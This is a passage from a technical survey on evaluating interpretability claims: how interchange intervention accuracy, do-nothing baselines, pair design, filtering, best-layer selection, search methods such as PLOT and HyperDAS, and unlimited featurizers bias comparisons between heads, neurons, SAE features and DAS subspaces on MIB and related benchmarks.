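Every kind of source changes the answer letter, apart from occasional coincidences, so an intervention that does nothing scores near zero on that variable. A random subspace still scores 19% on average and 28% at its best layer. DAS uses half the residual stream's dimensions for the answer letter, and a random half is large enough to transfer part of the source's answer. The random subspace therefore controls for the size of the edit as well as for the choice of pairs. A score of 33% would be some evidence for a claim about the answer letter but none for a claim about the answer position.

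The three city variables come from RAVEL, where a prompt might ask which continent Paris is on. When the benchmark tests one attribute, half of the base prompts ask about that attribute and half ask about another. An inert alignment passes every prompt about another attribute, and it passes a prompt about the tested attribute when the two cities share the value. If random subspaces change almost no answers here, the scores imply that the cities share a continent in about 22% of the relevant pairs, a language in about 10%, and a country in almost none. These percentages are inferred from the scores, but their order is plausible because there are few continents and many countries.

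On the language variable in Gemma-2, masked neurons average 54% and SAE features 53%, both below the random subspace's 55%. A reader who took 0% as the baseline would conclude that each unit captures about half of the variable. The averages include layers where the variable may be absent, and both units do better at their best layers.

In indirect object identification, the do-nothing score can make accuracy useless. MIB's high-level causal model predicts how strongly GPT-2 prefers the indirect object over the subject:

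$$
\text{logit difference}=0.048+2.005\,P+0.768\,T.
$$

$P$ is 1 normally and −1 if the swap inverts the position signal, and $T$ works the same way for the name signal. With no swap, the difference is 2.821. Inverting the position signal makes it −1.189, which changes the preferred name. Inverting the name signal only lowers it to 1.285, so the preferred name stays the same. Two of the three kinds of source invert the position signal, so an intervention that does nothing scores 33.3% on the position variable and 100% on the name variable. Muratore and Mathis measured exactly these values. On the name variable, a whole-head swap scores 95.7% and their own run of DAS scores 98.8%, both worse than doing nothing. Comparing units by accuracy would rank highest whichever had the least effect, which is a good reason for MIB to use squared error on this task.

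### Pairs that separate two variables

In the salmon question, the position and the answer letter predicted different outputs only when the source had new letters. On pairs that only move the right answer, an alignment that copies the source's answer letter would pass as an alignment for the position.

Non-separating pairs probably favour large units. A researcher who selects neurons, features or a subspace can copy only part of the vector, but this scores higher than copying all of it only if some pairs penalize copying too much. Muratore and Mathis tested 44 pairs in which the two variables predict different letters, at layer 17 of Gemma-2. Copying the full vector produced the answer predicted for the position on 45.5% of them, compared with 77.3% for DAS. DAS scored 100% on pairs that only move the answer, so those pairs alone could not distinguish it from a better alignment.

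The carry pairs are an example of a test that fails to separate its variables. Removing the carry from 17 + 75 should change the output from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the answer to the source sum, 11 + 71. In the appendix's example, the predicted output and the source's answer are likewise both 81. A swap that copied the whole answer, or just its tens digit, would pass without transferring any information about the carry.

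Mueller and colleagues noticed this problem in their results for Llama-3.1. On the carry-flipping pairs, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers. They attribute this to the tens digit of the output, which correlates perfectly with the carry in these pairs, and they report "total failure" on random pairs. The benchmark averages both kinds of pair. DAS's best layer scores 65%, compared with 25% for doing nothing, but this average could hide a result worse than doing nothing on the random pairs. An alignment that passed every carry-flipping pair and only 30% of the random pairs would also score 65%, although doing nothing would score about 50% on the random pairs.

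### Balancing change and no-change pairs

If every pair required a change in the output, an alignment for a city's country could pass by replacing everything the network represents about the city. If no pair required one, an alignment whose interventions had no effect would score best. RAVEL's even balance between the two kinds of pair is a compromise, and it affects how units rank.

The mix of counterfactual pairs can determine which of two alignments scores higher, even when the network and the edits stay the same. In an invented example, swapping a whole head gives the predicted new answer on 90% of pairs that require a change but preserves the old answer on only 40% of pairs that don't. Swapping a few SAE features gives the new answer on 40% and preserves the old one on 95%. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the head scores 65% and the features 67.5%. If three quarters of the pairs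 require a change, the head scores 77.5% and the features 53.75%. If only a quarter do, the head scores 52.5% and the features 81.25%.

This arithmetic implies that change pairs tend to favour heads and full vectors, while no-change pairs favour single neurons, narrow subspaces and small groups of features. The SAE's error term should strengthen the effect, because it always stays at its base value, which holds the output closer to the original answer. These are inferences about typical edits, and a large set of SAE features could still behave like a full-vector swap. Reporting $k$ and $c$ separately lets readers see the trade-off and weight the two differently if they prefer.

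The kind of source also affects scores. Half of the RAVEL sources are prompts that ask about an attribute, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without asking anything. Mueller and colleagues included the Wikipedia sentences partly to reduce false positives, in which the source's own answer matches the expected one. DAS scores lower on the Wikipedia sentences when it targets the country in Gemma-2, although it still finds a signal in the middle layers. Prompts that ask for an answer probably help large units most, since a vector near the end of the network may already contain an answer that the intervention can copy.

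### Dropping inputs the model gets wrong

MIB removes every pair in which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly. Without this filter, a swap could fail because the model can't answer the original inputs correctly, and the failure would reveal little about the alignment. The filter also makes the do-nothing score easy to calculate.

But filtering removes some kinds of pair more than others. On the colour questions, Gemma-2 answers all of the test sources correctly when only the position changes, 70% when the letters change, and 74% when both change. Of the 50 pairs of each kind, Muratore and Mathis therefore have 50, 35 and 37 left after filtering. Every lost pair had new letters, and these are the pairs that separate the position from the answer letter. Qwen-2.5 gets only 52% and 60% of the sources with new letters right, so its test set loses even more of them.

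MIB weights the three kinds of pair equally, so the do-nothing score stays at 33%. Pooling the 122 surviving pairs would lower it to 35/122, or 28.7%, for reasons unrelated to the units. Equal weighting doesn't restore the lost pairs, though, so the score describes how the position variable behaves only on prompts the model can already handle, and those prompts differ between models.

Within one model, the filter gives every unit the same inputs, so it doesn't obviously favour heads over features, but it can favour one way of fitting a unit over another. Muratore and Mathis trained two subspaces of the same size on school science questions, one to reproduce the model's own probabilities over the four options and the other on the official answers. On MIB's filtered pairs, the subspace trained on official answers scored slightly higher, 71.45% against 70.03%, but the gap was no larger than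 the variation between training runs.

They then tested both subspaces on pairs whose source question the model gets wrong, counting a swap as successful if the base run took on the model's own wrong answer. The subspace trained on the model's probabilities succeeded on 85.9% of these 111 pairs, and the other on 72.1%. The model's mistakes are relevant evidence if the aim is to explain what it computes, and filtering out these pairs hides most of the difference between the two subspaces. In a comparison of units, filtered pairs probably make any unit that a researcher has selected using correct answers look better than it is, including masked neurons and SAE features.

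### Mild and severe swaps

Asiaee's main experiment varies only how much of the network each intervention replaces. The network classifies images of handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee compressed this layer to fewer units in several ways and treated each smaller network as the high-level model of the original. In every trial, each retained coordinate had a fixed probability of taking its value from a second image, in both networks at once. The score is the share of trials in which the two networks predicted the same digit.

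One compression method merges units using learned linear maps with an offset. With 256 units retained, it scores 0.984 when each coordinate has a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.559 when the chance is 50%. Both scores are correct, so whether the abstraction looks nearly perfect or poor depends on the swap probability.

| Compression method | Units kept | A tenth swapped | Half swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
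| Merging units | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping the most variable units | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Keeping random units | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Merging units | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Keeping the most variable units | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |

At 128 retained units, the order of the top two methods depends on the swap probability. Merging units leads by 0.039 under mild swaps and trails by 0.010 under severe ones. The second gap is well within the error of 0.046 on each estimate, so the experiment shows that a clear lead can disappear, but not that the order reverses.

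Mild swaps also make different methods score similarly. Keeping a random half of the units scores 0.954, only 0.036 below the best method. This is plausibly because replacing a tenth of the coordinates seldom changes the predicted digit, so two networks can agree without responding to the intervention in the same way. If so, the do-nothing score would be high, as it is when most pairs require no change.

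The experiment compares compressed networks, and its results don't transfer directly to claims about one variable in a language model. To test such a claim, a researcher normally swaps all the units it covers at once. But the severity of the swap still depends on how much the source differs from the base, and a score from two nearly identical prompts is weak evidence about unrelated ones. Asiaee recommends reporting results over a small family of intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

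### Pairs for fitting and new labels for testing

DAS and mask learning use swap results to choose their coordinates, so they need pairs before scoring starts. Muratore and Mathis measured how much MIB's careful pairing helps this training. They fitted 16-dimensional subspaces for the answer position at layer 17 of Gemma-2, varied the training pairs, and kept the scoring pairs fixed.

The first test kept the same bases and sources but shuffled their pairings. The subspace's accuracy fell by 0.07 points, from 89.94% to 89.87%, when the training targets came from the model's own probabilities, and by 1.34 points when they came from the algorithm. Drawing the sources only from the 108 prompts that also served as bases lowered accuracy much more, by a further 5.63 points to 84.24% with targets from the model's probabilities. Random pairing over all 383 prompts that the model answers correctly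 brought accuracy back up to 90.84%.

The variety of sources mattered much more than the exact pairing, at least for this variable and site. A fair comparison should therefore use the same pool of training sources for DAS and mask learning. The loss of 5.63 points is more than half of the nine-point gap in MIB between DAS and masked neurons at their best layers for this variable. A head chosen from earlier work gains nothing from a larger training pool, so richer training data probably favours the fitted units over it.

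The experiment does not justify pairing the scoring inputs at random, because random pairing changes how many pairs require a new answer and how many distinguish the two variables. With four equally common positions, for example, random pairs would have the same position a quarter of the time, and the do-nothing score would be 25% instead of 33%.

Muratore and Mathis also tested whether the fitted subspaces, once frozen, still worked when the options were relabelled in the base, the source or both. With lowercase letters on both sides, every learned subspace scored 100%. With digits in the source and the original letters in the base, scores were 92.4% to 95.8%. But with digits in the base and letters in the source, only 45.3% to 49.3% of swaps produced the digit at the source's position. The model answers 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly, so it can do the task in this format.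 With no intervention, the score is 32%.

Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspace holds the position in a form independent of the source's labels, and that the model relies on more than this subspace when it answers with digits. DAS showed the same pattern as their method. The claim that "this subspace holds the answer position" would therefore be too broad, even though the subspace scores about 90% on the benchmark's pairs.

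The 16-dimensional subspace's perfect score on lowercase prompts is weaker evidence than it appears, because copying the whole residual stream vector also scores 100% on them, against 75.3% with the original labels. If the lowercase options always run from a to d, each position has the same letter in every prompt, and the test can't separate the two variables.

### Causal scrubbing

In the tests described so far, the researcher chooses the input pairs and uses the hypothesis to predict their outcomes. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the hypothesis also determines which replacement activations the researcher may use, and the hypothesis passes if these replacements preserve the model's behaviour. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

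In the network that adds x, y and z, an interchange intervention on the base (1, 2, 3) might use the source (4, 5, 6) at the site that supposedly holds x + y. If the site does hold x + y, the output should change from 6 to 12. Causal scrubbing would instead use only sources whose first two numbers also sum to 3, such as (0, 3, 8) or (2, 1, 5), and under the same hypothesis the output should stay at 6. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis may come from any input in the dataset.

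Replacing the activation at an inert site doesn't change the output, because nothing there affects it. But if the hypothesis says that x + y matters only at that site, it implies that the real location is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the activation at the real location with one from an arbitrary input, and the network no longer gives the right answer. This penalizes the hypothesis for leaving out an important part of the network, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention lets everything outside the chosen units respond normally.

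However, causal scrubbing never compares the network's output with the output of the hypothesized algorithm. Suppose a researcher wrongly proposed that the network computes x + y and then subtracts z. The replacement inputs for x + y and for z would be the same as under the correct hypothesis, so the network would still output 6 and the wrong hypothesis would pass the test. After the swap with (4, 5, 6), however, the proposed algorithm gives 9 − 3 = 6 while the network outputs 12, so interchange intervention accuracy would detect the mistake.

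Causal scrubbing prescribes the interventions, so researchers can no longer pick only the pairs that suit a favoured unit. They still choose the dataset that the replacements come from, so the result depends on the distribution of inputs. The method may also penalise small units more than large ones. A hypothesis that a single neuron holds a variable implies that the rest of its layer is irrelevant to that variable, so causal scrubbing can replace all the other neurons in the layer. A hypothesis about the whole layer leaves much less to replace. This is an inference from the procedure, but it suggests that the bias towards large units could return even when nobody selects the pairs by hand.

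## Choosing where in the network to intervene

Two groups can test their claims on the same input pairs but intervene in different parts of the network, and the location may matter more than the choice of unit. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) replaced the whole residual stream vector at the last token of colour questions in Gemma-2, using only pairs in which the right answer's position differs between base and source. With the same unit, variable and algorithm at both layers, none of the swaps at layer 6 produced the answer the algorithm predicts when the position is swapped, while about 77% did at layer 17.

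### Swapping the full vector at different depths

A transformer predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. Swapping the full vector there makes the network give its answer to the source input. When the variable being tested is the answer letter, the algorithm predicts the same output, so the swap must succeed on every pair of inputs that the model answers correctly. In MIB's results for Gemma-2, the full-vector swap scores 100% on the answer letter at its best layer but averages 61% over all layers, because in early layers the answer hasn't yet reached the swapped vector.

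At the answer position, which is the last token, the best layer scores 77%. It must lie between the first layers and the last, because a swap at either end should score only about 33%. After the final layer, a swap copies the source's answer, which is right only when the source moves the answer and keeps the base's letters. This is one of MIB's three equally weighted kinds of source. In the first layers, a swap changes nothing, so it should score the same as no intervention, which is also 33%.

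A perfect score for the answer letter late in the network is weak evidence for any unit that covers much of the vector, because it may show only that the network had already computed the answer. The test is harder for a claim about a few heads in the middle of the network, since later layers still have to turn the heads' output into an answer.

### The mean and the best layer

MIB summarizes each method by its mean score over layers and its score at the best layer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists both for the benchmark's baselines, alongside results from a competition that used MIB. The table gives some of the baseline results for Gemma-2 as percentages, with the best-layer score in brackets.

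| Variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| City's continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City's language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |

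On the answer letter, the full vector ranks last when accuracy is averaged across layers but first when methods are compared at their best layers. DAS scores 11 points higher than masked neurons on average but two points lower at the best layer. The order also reverses on the easier school science questions, where DAS averages 88% and masked neurons 82%, but their best-layer scores are 94% and 99%.

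The ranking of neurons and SAE features also depends on whether we compare means or best layers. Neurons have the higher mean on all six variables, but SAE features have the higher best layer on three of them (the carry, the continent and the language). These gaps are only one or two points, so they are better evidence for a tie than for either ranking. On the answer position, neurons lead clearly on both the mean and the best layer.

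Accuracy at the best layer shows whether the variable can be found anywhere in the network using a given unit. Mean accuracy across layers measures how well a method does at a layer that nobody has selected. Suppose one unit scores 100% at 10 of 26 layers and zero elsewhere, while another scores 60% at every layer. The first has a lower mean (38% versus 60%), but it is much better evidence that some site holds the variable.

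A high mean isn't always good, because the mean includes layers where the variable may not exist yet. On the answer letter, DAS averages 34 points more than swapping the full vector. A subspace can beat the full vector by leaving out information that interferes with the swap, or by triggering a response that the network never produces on ordinary inputs. The mean doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Neither summary directly tests a claim about a specific site. For the claim "these neurons in layer 17 hold the position", the relevant score is the one at layer 17.

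### What picking the best site adds to a score

Mueller and colleagues choose a few token positions by hand for each MIB task. At each layer they keep the token with the highest score, and then they report the mean and the maximum over layers. Because the maximum is just the highest of these layer scores, they select the best layer on the same pairs they use to score it. The benchmark has separate training, validation and test sets, so researchers could instead choose a site on validation pairs and score it on test pairs.

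This inflates the score, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly lucky. If $N$ independent sites all have true accuracy $p$, and each is scored on $n$ pairs, then approximately

$$
\mathbb E[\text{best score}]\approx p+a_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},
$$

where $a_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Two tokens in each of Gemma-2's 26 layers make 52 sites, and $a_{52}$ is about 2.26. With a true accuracy of 80% and 125 pairs, which is close to the 122 that survive filtering for the colour questions, the standard error is 3.6 points. The best site will then score about 88% on average, although no site is better than 80%.

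Real sites are far from independent. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, and the same pairs test all of them, so their errors tend to be correlated. Often only a few layers score close to the top. Both facts reduce the gain from picking the best site, so 88% is a rough upper limit. With the equivalent of five independent sites, the best score would be about 84%. Using more pairs also reduces the gain. With 1,000 pairs, the size of MIB's arithmetic test sets before filtering, even 52 independent sites would raise the best score only to about 83%.

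If the same pairs are also used to choose between two tokens at each layer, the mean over layers rises too, by up to about two points in this example. Giving every unit the same number of sites doesn't fully cancel the effect. Measurement noise is greatest when accuracy is near 50%, so a unit with a true accuracy of 50% would gain about 10 points from choosing among 52 sites, while a unit at 80% would gain about eight.

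Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting on one set of pairs, choosing the site and other settings on a second, and scoring on a third, with no base question shared between sets. This removes the selection bonus from the final score and is simpler than the corrections for multiple comparisons that a ranking of claims may also need.

### Units don't have access to the same sites

Researchers can fit a subspace or a mask over neurons wherever they can record a vector. To test SAE features, they need a dictionary trained at that site, and public dictionaries cover only some models and sites. For example, MIB has no SAE result for Qwen-2.5. Without a dictionary, a claim about SAE features is untested, and researchers should not count it as a failure when they average scores.

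Limited coverage also makes the summaries harder to compare. If a model has dictionaries at only three of its 26 layers, the mean for SAE features would cover those three layers while the mean for neurons would cover all 26, so the difference might come entirely from which layers were included. The best SAE score would also be inflated less by chance. If every site had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of three independent sites would score about 83% on 125 pairs, and the best of 26 would score about 87%. A larger danger is that none of the three layers holds the variable in usable form.

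A claim about named heads leaves the least choice of where to intervene, because moving the test to another layer means testing different heads. If a head scores 80% at its fixed site and a subspace scores 86% at the best of many layers, luck in the search could explain much of the gap.

Some variables may also be spread over several tokens or layers, and a protocol that swaps one vector at a time would then give every unit too low a score. This is less of a problem for claims about groups of heads, because the researcher swaps all of the group's outputs together. But allowing more sites doesn't always help. In one of Chang and colleagues' searches, the edit for the answer position used 705 principal components from five layers of Gemma-2, while in another it used 141 components from layer 17 alone. Both searches averaged 76.4% over five runs; the component counts are from the first run.

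### Searching for layers with PLOT

A full DAS search trains a new subspace for every combination of layer and number of dimensions. For the two variables of the colour questions, 26 layers and 10 subspace sizes require 520 training runs. PLOT reduces this computation by comparing how swaps affect the output before training any subspace.

1. For each fitting pair, the researcher swaps a variable in the algorithm and records the change in the output. The record has one number for each letter of the alphabet, with 1 for the new answer and −1 for the old one.
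2. The researcher swaps each candidate site in the network and records how much the logit of each letter changes.
3. Averaging these changes within each of the three kinds of source, and then rescaling them, gives every variable and every site a list of 78 numbers, called its signature.
4. An optimal transport calculation distributes weight from the variables to the sites with the most similar signatures.
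5. For each variable, the researcher takes the six layers with the most weight, swaps the full vector at each on calibration pairs, and keeps the layer with the highest interchange intervention accuracy.
6. The search then continues inside that layer, over groups of neurons or principal components. Alternatively, DAS learns a subspace there.

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of places to another. If $u_i$ is the signature of variable $i$, $v_j$ is the signature of site $j$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight that goes from one to the other, PLOT minimizes

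$$
\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu\otimes\nu)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{sites}}\,\|\,\nu),
$$

while every variable must send out all of its weight. The first term charges for matching dissimilar signatures. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, $\mu$ and $\nu$ spread weight evenly over the variables and the sites, and $\pi_{\text{sites}}$ is the weight that each site receives in total. The second term makes the calculation faster by smoothing the weights. The third discourages uneven use of the sites but permits it.

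Allowing layers to receive unequal shares matters because most layers are irrelevant to any given variable. When Chang and colleagues forced every layer to receive an equal share, the search for the answer position chose layer 6 in all five runs, and swaps there scored zero. With the looser rule, it chose layer 17 three times and layer 19 twice. For the answer letter, both versions chose layer 24, where a full-vector swap scored 97% to 99% on the calibration pairs.

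The next table gives their test accuracies, averaged over five runs, and the layers chosen in the first run. All test pairs require the variable to change, so an intervention that does nothing should score about zero.

| Method | Position | Its layer | Letter | Its layer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, all layers | 92.2% | 17 | 87.0% | 20 | 510 |
| DAS at PLOT's layer | 88.1% | 17 | 86.9% | 24 | 25 |
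| PLOT, principal components | 76.4% | 17 | 95.8% | 24 | 68 |
| PLOT, neurons | 76.3% | 17 | 90.3% | 24 | 49 |
| Masked principal components | 77.0% | 17 | 94.4% | 23 | 15 |
| Masked neurons | 78.8% | 17 | 66.1% | 23 | 14 |
| Masked SAE features | 71.3% | 20 | 79.9% | 23 | 15 |

Searching with PLOT first makes DAS about 20 times faster, but lowers its accuracy by four points on the position and by almost nothing on the letter. The loss on the position may come from the two runs that settled on layer 19. PLOT's own edits multiply the change in the chosen coordinates by a tunable strength, so they are not always plain swaps and can push a coordinate beyond its source value.

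The benefit of the transport calculation itself is less clear. Chang and colleagues also ranked sites directly by their interchange intervention accuracy on the fitting pairs. For neurons, this averaged 85.3% over the two variables, compared with 83.3% for standard PLOT and 86.2% for a version with a different signature. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Searching layer by layer first seems to matter more. With that second signature, a search over neurons in all layers at once scored below 1%, and anyone who saw only that result would conclude that neurons don't hold the variables.

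PLOT is also biased towards layers that suit the largest unit, because it picks a layer by swapping the full vector. For the answer letter, these tend to be late layers, where the answer is already present. In the first run, an unrestricted DAS search chose layer 20, while PLOT directed DAS to layer 24. The two layers had nearly equal scores, but they support different accounts of where the network forms the answer.

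Searching more of the network can also show that a type of unit works after earlier tests had ruled it out. In Geiger and colleagues' equality task from 2023, groups of neighbouring neurons scored at most 0.60 in the first layer, far below DAS. Chang and colleagues trained a network of the same size on this task and used PLOT to select from all 48 neurons in its three layers. The selected neurons scored 0.993, against 0.997 for DAS. The scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the network and test pairs were new. Still, much of the apparent advantage of subspaces over neurons probably came from restricting which neurons could be combined.

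### Searching for tokens with HyperDAS

On the colour questions, PLOT keeps the token fixed and searches for a layer. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the layer and trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose which source token to copy from, which base token to overwrite, and which 128-dimensional subspace to swap. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city" and Llama3-8B's hidden vectors for the base and source inputs.

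The HyperDAS paper tests its method on five kinds of entity from RAVEL and compares it with a version of DAS that always intervenes on the entity's last token. HyperDAS scored 84.7% and the fixed-token version 76.0%, where each score is the average of the success rates on pairs where the output should change and pairs where it shouldn't. Each figure comes from the best layer between 10 and 15. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation in training, and it selected more than one token 53% of the time.

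The results for cities suggest that better token choice does not explain the whole gain. The main version of HyperDAS usually reads from the last token of a three-token city name and writes to the second-to-last. A variant that treats base and source alike tends to use the last token for both, like the fixed-token baseline. On cities, the variant averages 84%, the main version 82% and the baseline 67%. Most of the gain there must come from something other than token choice, such as the hypernetwork's ability to adapt the subspace to each pair of inputs.

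Reading from one token and writing to another also changes the claim an intervention supports. An ordinary interchange intervention reads and writes at the same site, so it supports the claim that the site holds a variable. If the two sites differ, the result shows that information from one can have the right effect at the other. At layer 29, HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as code, although earlier work had not found city attributes stored there. The punctuation tokens may really store these attributes, or they may just be a convenient place to change the output.

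A search that can pick a new site for every pair has another shortcut. If the hypernetwork had access to which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could intervene on the city when the answer should change and do nothing when it shouldn't. It would then pass both kinds of pair without finding a subspace specific to the country. Sun and colleagues therefore hide that part of the base prompt from the hypernetwork. They also penalize blends of many tokens during training and force one-to-one choices during testing. In one comparison, a model trained with too strong a penalty scored about 94% while it could still blend tokens, but failed completely when restricted to one-to-one choices.

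### Comparing claims made at different sites

A fair comparison should score each claim twice, once at its own site and once at a site that all the claims share. The score at its own site tests the claim as stated. If that site was found by a search, the researcher should run the search on pairs not used for scoring and report how many candidate sites it covered. Scoring at the shared site rules out location as an explanation for differences in score between units.

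The shared site must be one where every type of unit is available. For a claim about heads, it can be the output of those heads, since researchers can fit neurons and subspaces there too. SAE features can be included only if someone has trained a dictionary on that output. If nobody has, the comparison should leave the SAE entry blank, because moving everything to the residual stream would change the claim about heads. If several sites are possible, reporting results for more than one is safer than using full-vector swaps to choose a site, which would favour large units.

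Chang and colleagues' results illustrate how to interpret the two scores. On the answer position, masked neurons led masked SAE features by 7.5 points, but in the first run the neurons were in layer 17 and the features in layer 20. Either the type of unit or the layer could explain the gap, and only testing both types at the same layer would settle it. On the answer letter, both were in layer 23 in that run, and the features led by 13.8 points. The layer is a much less likely explanation there, although the mask selected far more neurons (1,142) than features (166).

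## Limiting how freely each claim can be fitted

Even at the same site and on the same pairs, two claims can differ in how much a researcher can adjust them before scoring. A researcher who tests a head named in earlier work has nothing to adjust, while one who tests a subspace can rotate it in thousands of ways until the swaps succeed. If the subspace scores higher, the network may store the variable in directions that span several neurons, or the researcher may just have had more chances to find something that works.

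### Counting the options

Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 numbers in its residual stream at each token. For the answer position in multiple-choice questions, DAS learns a 16-dimensional subspace of this vector. Writing down 16 directions takes 16 × 2,304 = 36,864 numbers, but not all of them are free. The directions must have unit length and be perpendicular to each other, and rotating them within the subspace doesn't change the swap. A subspace of $k$ dimensions inside a vector of $d$ dimensions therefore has

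$$
k(d-k)=16\times(2304-16)=36{,}608
$$

free parameters.

A mask over the neurons of the same vector requires 2,304 on-off choices. A mask over SAE features requires one choice per feature, so the number depends on the dictionary's width. Mueller and colleagues use the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for this model, which come in several widths. A dictionary of 16,384 features would require about seven times as many choices as the neuron mask.

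Bits give a rough common scale for comparing on-off choices with continuous parameters. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking 4 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads takes about 24 bits, picking 16 of 2,304 neurons takes about 134, and picking 16 of 16,384 features takes about 180. A subspace varies continuously, so it has no fixed number of bits, but even one bit per free parameter would come to 36,608 bits.

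Claims about whole heads also allow some fitting. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues tried different subsets of the four subject-inhibition heads for each variable. Three heads worked best for the position and the remaining one for the name. Four heads have only 15 non-empty subsets, so choosing the best subset could not raise accuracy much by chance.

How freely DAS can fit the data also varies between tasks, because Mueller and colleagues use larger subspaces for some variables and have far more training data for others. The colour questions supply only about 100 base prompts, which give about 300 pairs when each is matched with the three kinds of source. The table gives approximate figures for Gemma-2.

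| Variable | Dimensions | Free parameters | Training pairs | Parameters per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | 16 | 36,608 | 300 | 122 |
| Letter, colour questions | 1,152 | 1,327,104 | 300 | 4,400 |
| Position, science questions | 16 | 36,608 | 9,000 | 4 |
| City attributes | 288 | 580,608 | 30,000 | 19 |
| Carry | 16 | 36,608 | 30,000 | 1.2 |

Having many free parameters doesn't guarantee a high score. DAS has the same number of free parameters for the carry as for the answer position, but its best layer scores 35% on the carry and 93% on the position in the colour questions. So a subspace search can fail when the network has no suitable subspace. Parameter counts show where overfitting is possible, but we need experiments to measure how much occurs.

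### An unlimited search can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the search has no limit at all. They let the featurizer be any invertible function, with a separate one for each layer, and proved that some featurizer then gives a perfect match between the network and the algorithm. Every interchange intervention has the predicted effect, so IIA is 100%. The theorem requires five assumptions:

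- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden vector that makes the network give it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
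- The network solves the task.

The network that adds x, y and z illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the hypothesis is that one coordinate holds x + y.

1. No two inputs share a hidden vector, so we can choose new coordinates in which every single coordinate identifies the whole input. For the base (1, 2, 3), let each coordinate hold the code 123, and for the source (4, 5, 6), the code 456.
2. The coordinate assigned to x + y now determines x + y, since anyone who knows the input can work out the sum. The spare coordinate still identifies the base after a swap.
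3. The swap produces the combination 456 and 123. No ordinary input produces this combination, because an ordinary input puts the same code in every coordinate. The featurizer's inverse is therefore still free to send it anywhere.
4. The algorithm predicts 12 for this swap. We pick an unused hidden vector from which the network outputs 12, and define the inverse so that it sends the combination there.
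5. We do the same for every other swap, and then repeat the construction at later layers.

The proof always has unused hidden vectors to choose from, because the swaps can be numbered in a list, while every answer has a continuous region of hidden vectors that produce it, and such a region contains more points than any list.

Now suppose the hypothesis is that the coordinate holds y alone. The algorithm then predicts 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 for the same swap, so we map the same combination to a vector that produces 9, without changing the network. The featurizer is a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions, and the network only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce each answer.

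"Any network maps to any algorithm" is a fair summary of the theorem only with some qualifications. The algorithm must give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, so the theorem covers only different ways of solving the same task. It shows that a suitable featurizer exists, but not that training would find it from a limited number of examples. The proof also uses hidden vectors with unlimited precision, which real computers lack. The theorem does not apply to rotations, because they preserve the distances between vectors and so can't send individual points wherever the proof requires.

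What the theorem does establish is that a perfect IIA is not evidence for an algorithm unless something has limited the featurizer.

### What flexible featurizers achieve in practice

To test how much of this can be achieved through training, Sutter and colleagues compared three featurizers. The first leaves the neurons as they are and adds them to the swap one at a time, always choosing the neuron that helps most. The second is a rotation, as in DAS. The third, and most flexible, is a reversible network. Each of its layers uses part of the vector to change the rest, so that a later step can undo the change exactly. More or wider layers make this featurizer more powerful.

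Their first task was the equality task from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper. They trained each featurizer on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 held-out ones. With a rotation as the featurizer, IIA for the two equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network holds them in earlier layers. With the reversible network as the featurizer, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer suggested where the variables are held.

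They then repeated the search on a network with random weights, which had never learned the task. In the best of five runs, the most powerful featurizer scored over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for constant guessing. As the network learned the task, simpler featurizers gradually reached higher scores too.

The experiments on indirect object identification used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. The hypothesis was that the model stores whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A reversible network with eight layers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task.

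The eight-layer featurizer scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Featurizers with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model.

These scores come from held-out pairs, but for Pythia the names in the test pairs also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. The perfect score on random language models therefore holds for new combinations of names seen in training.

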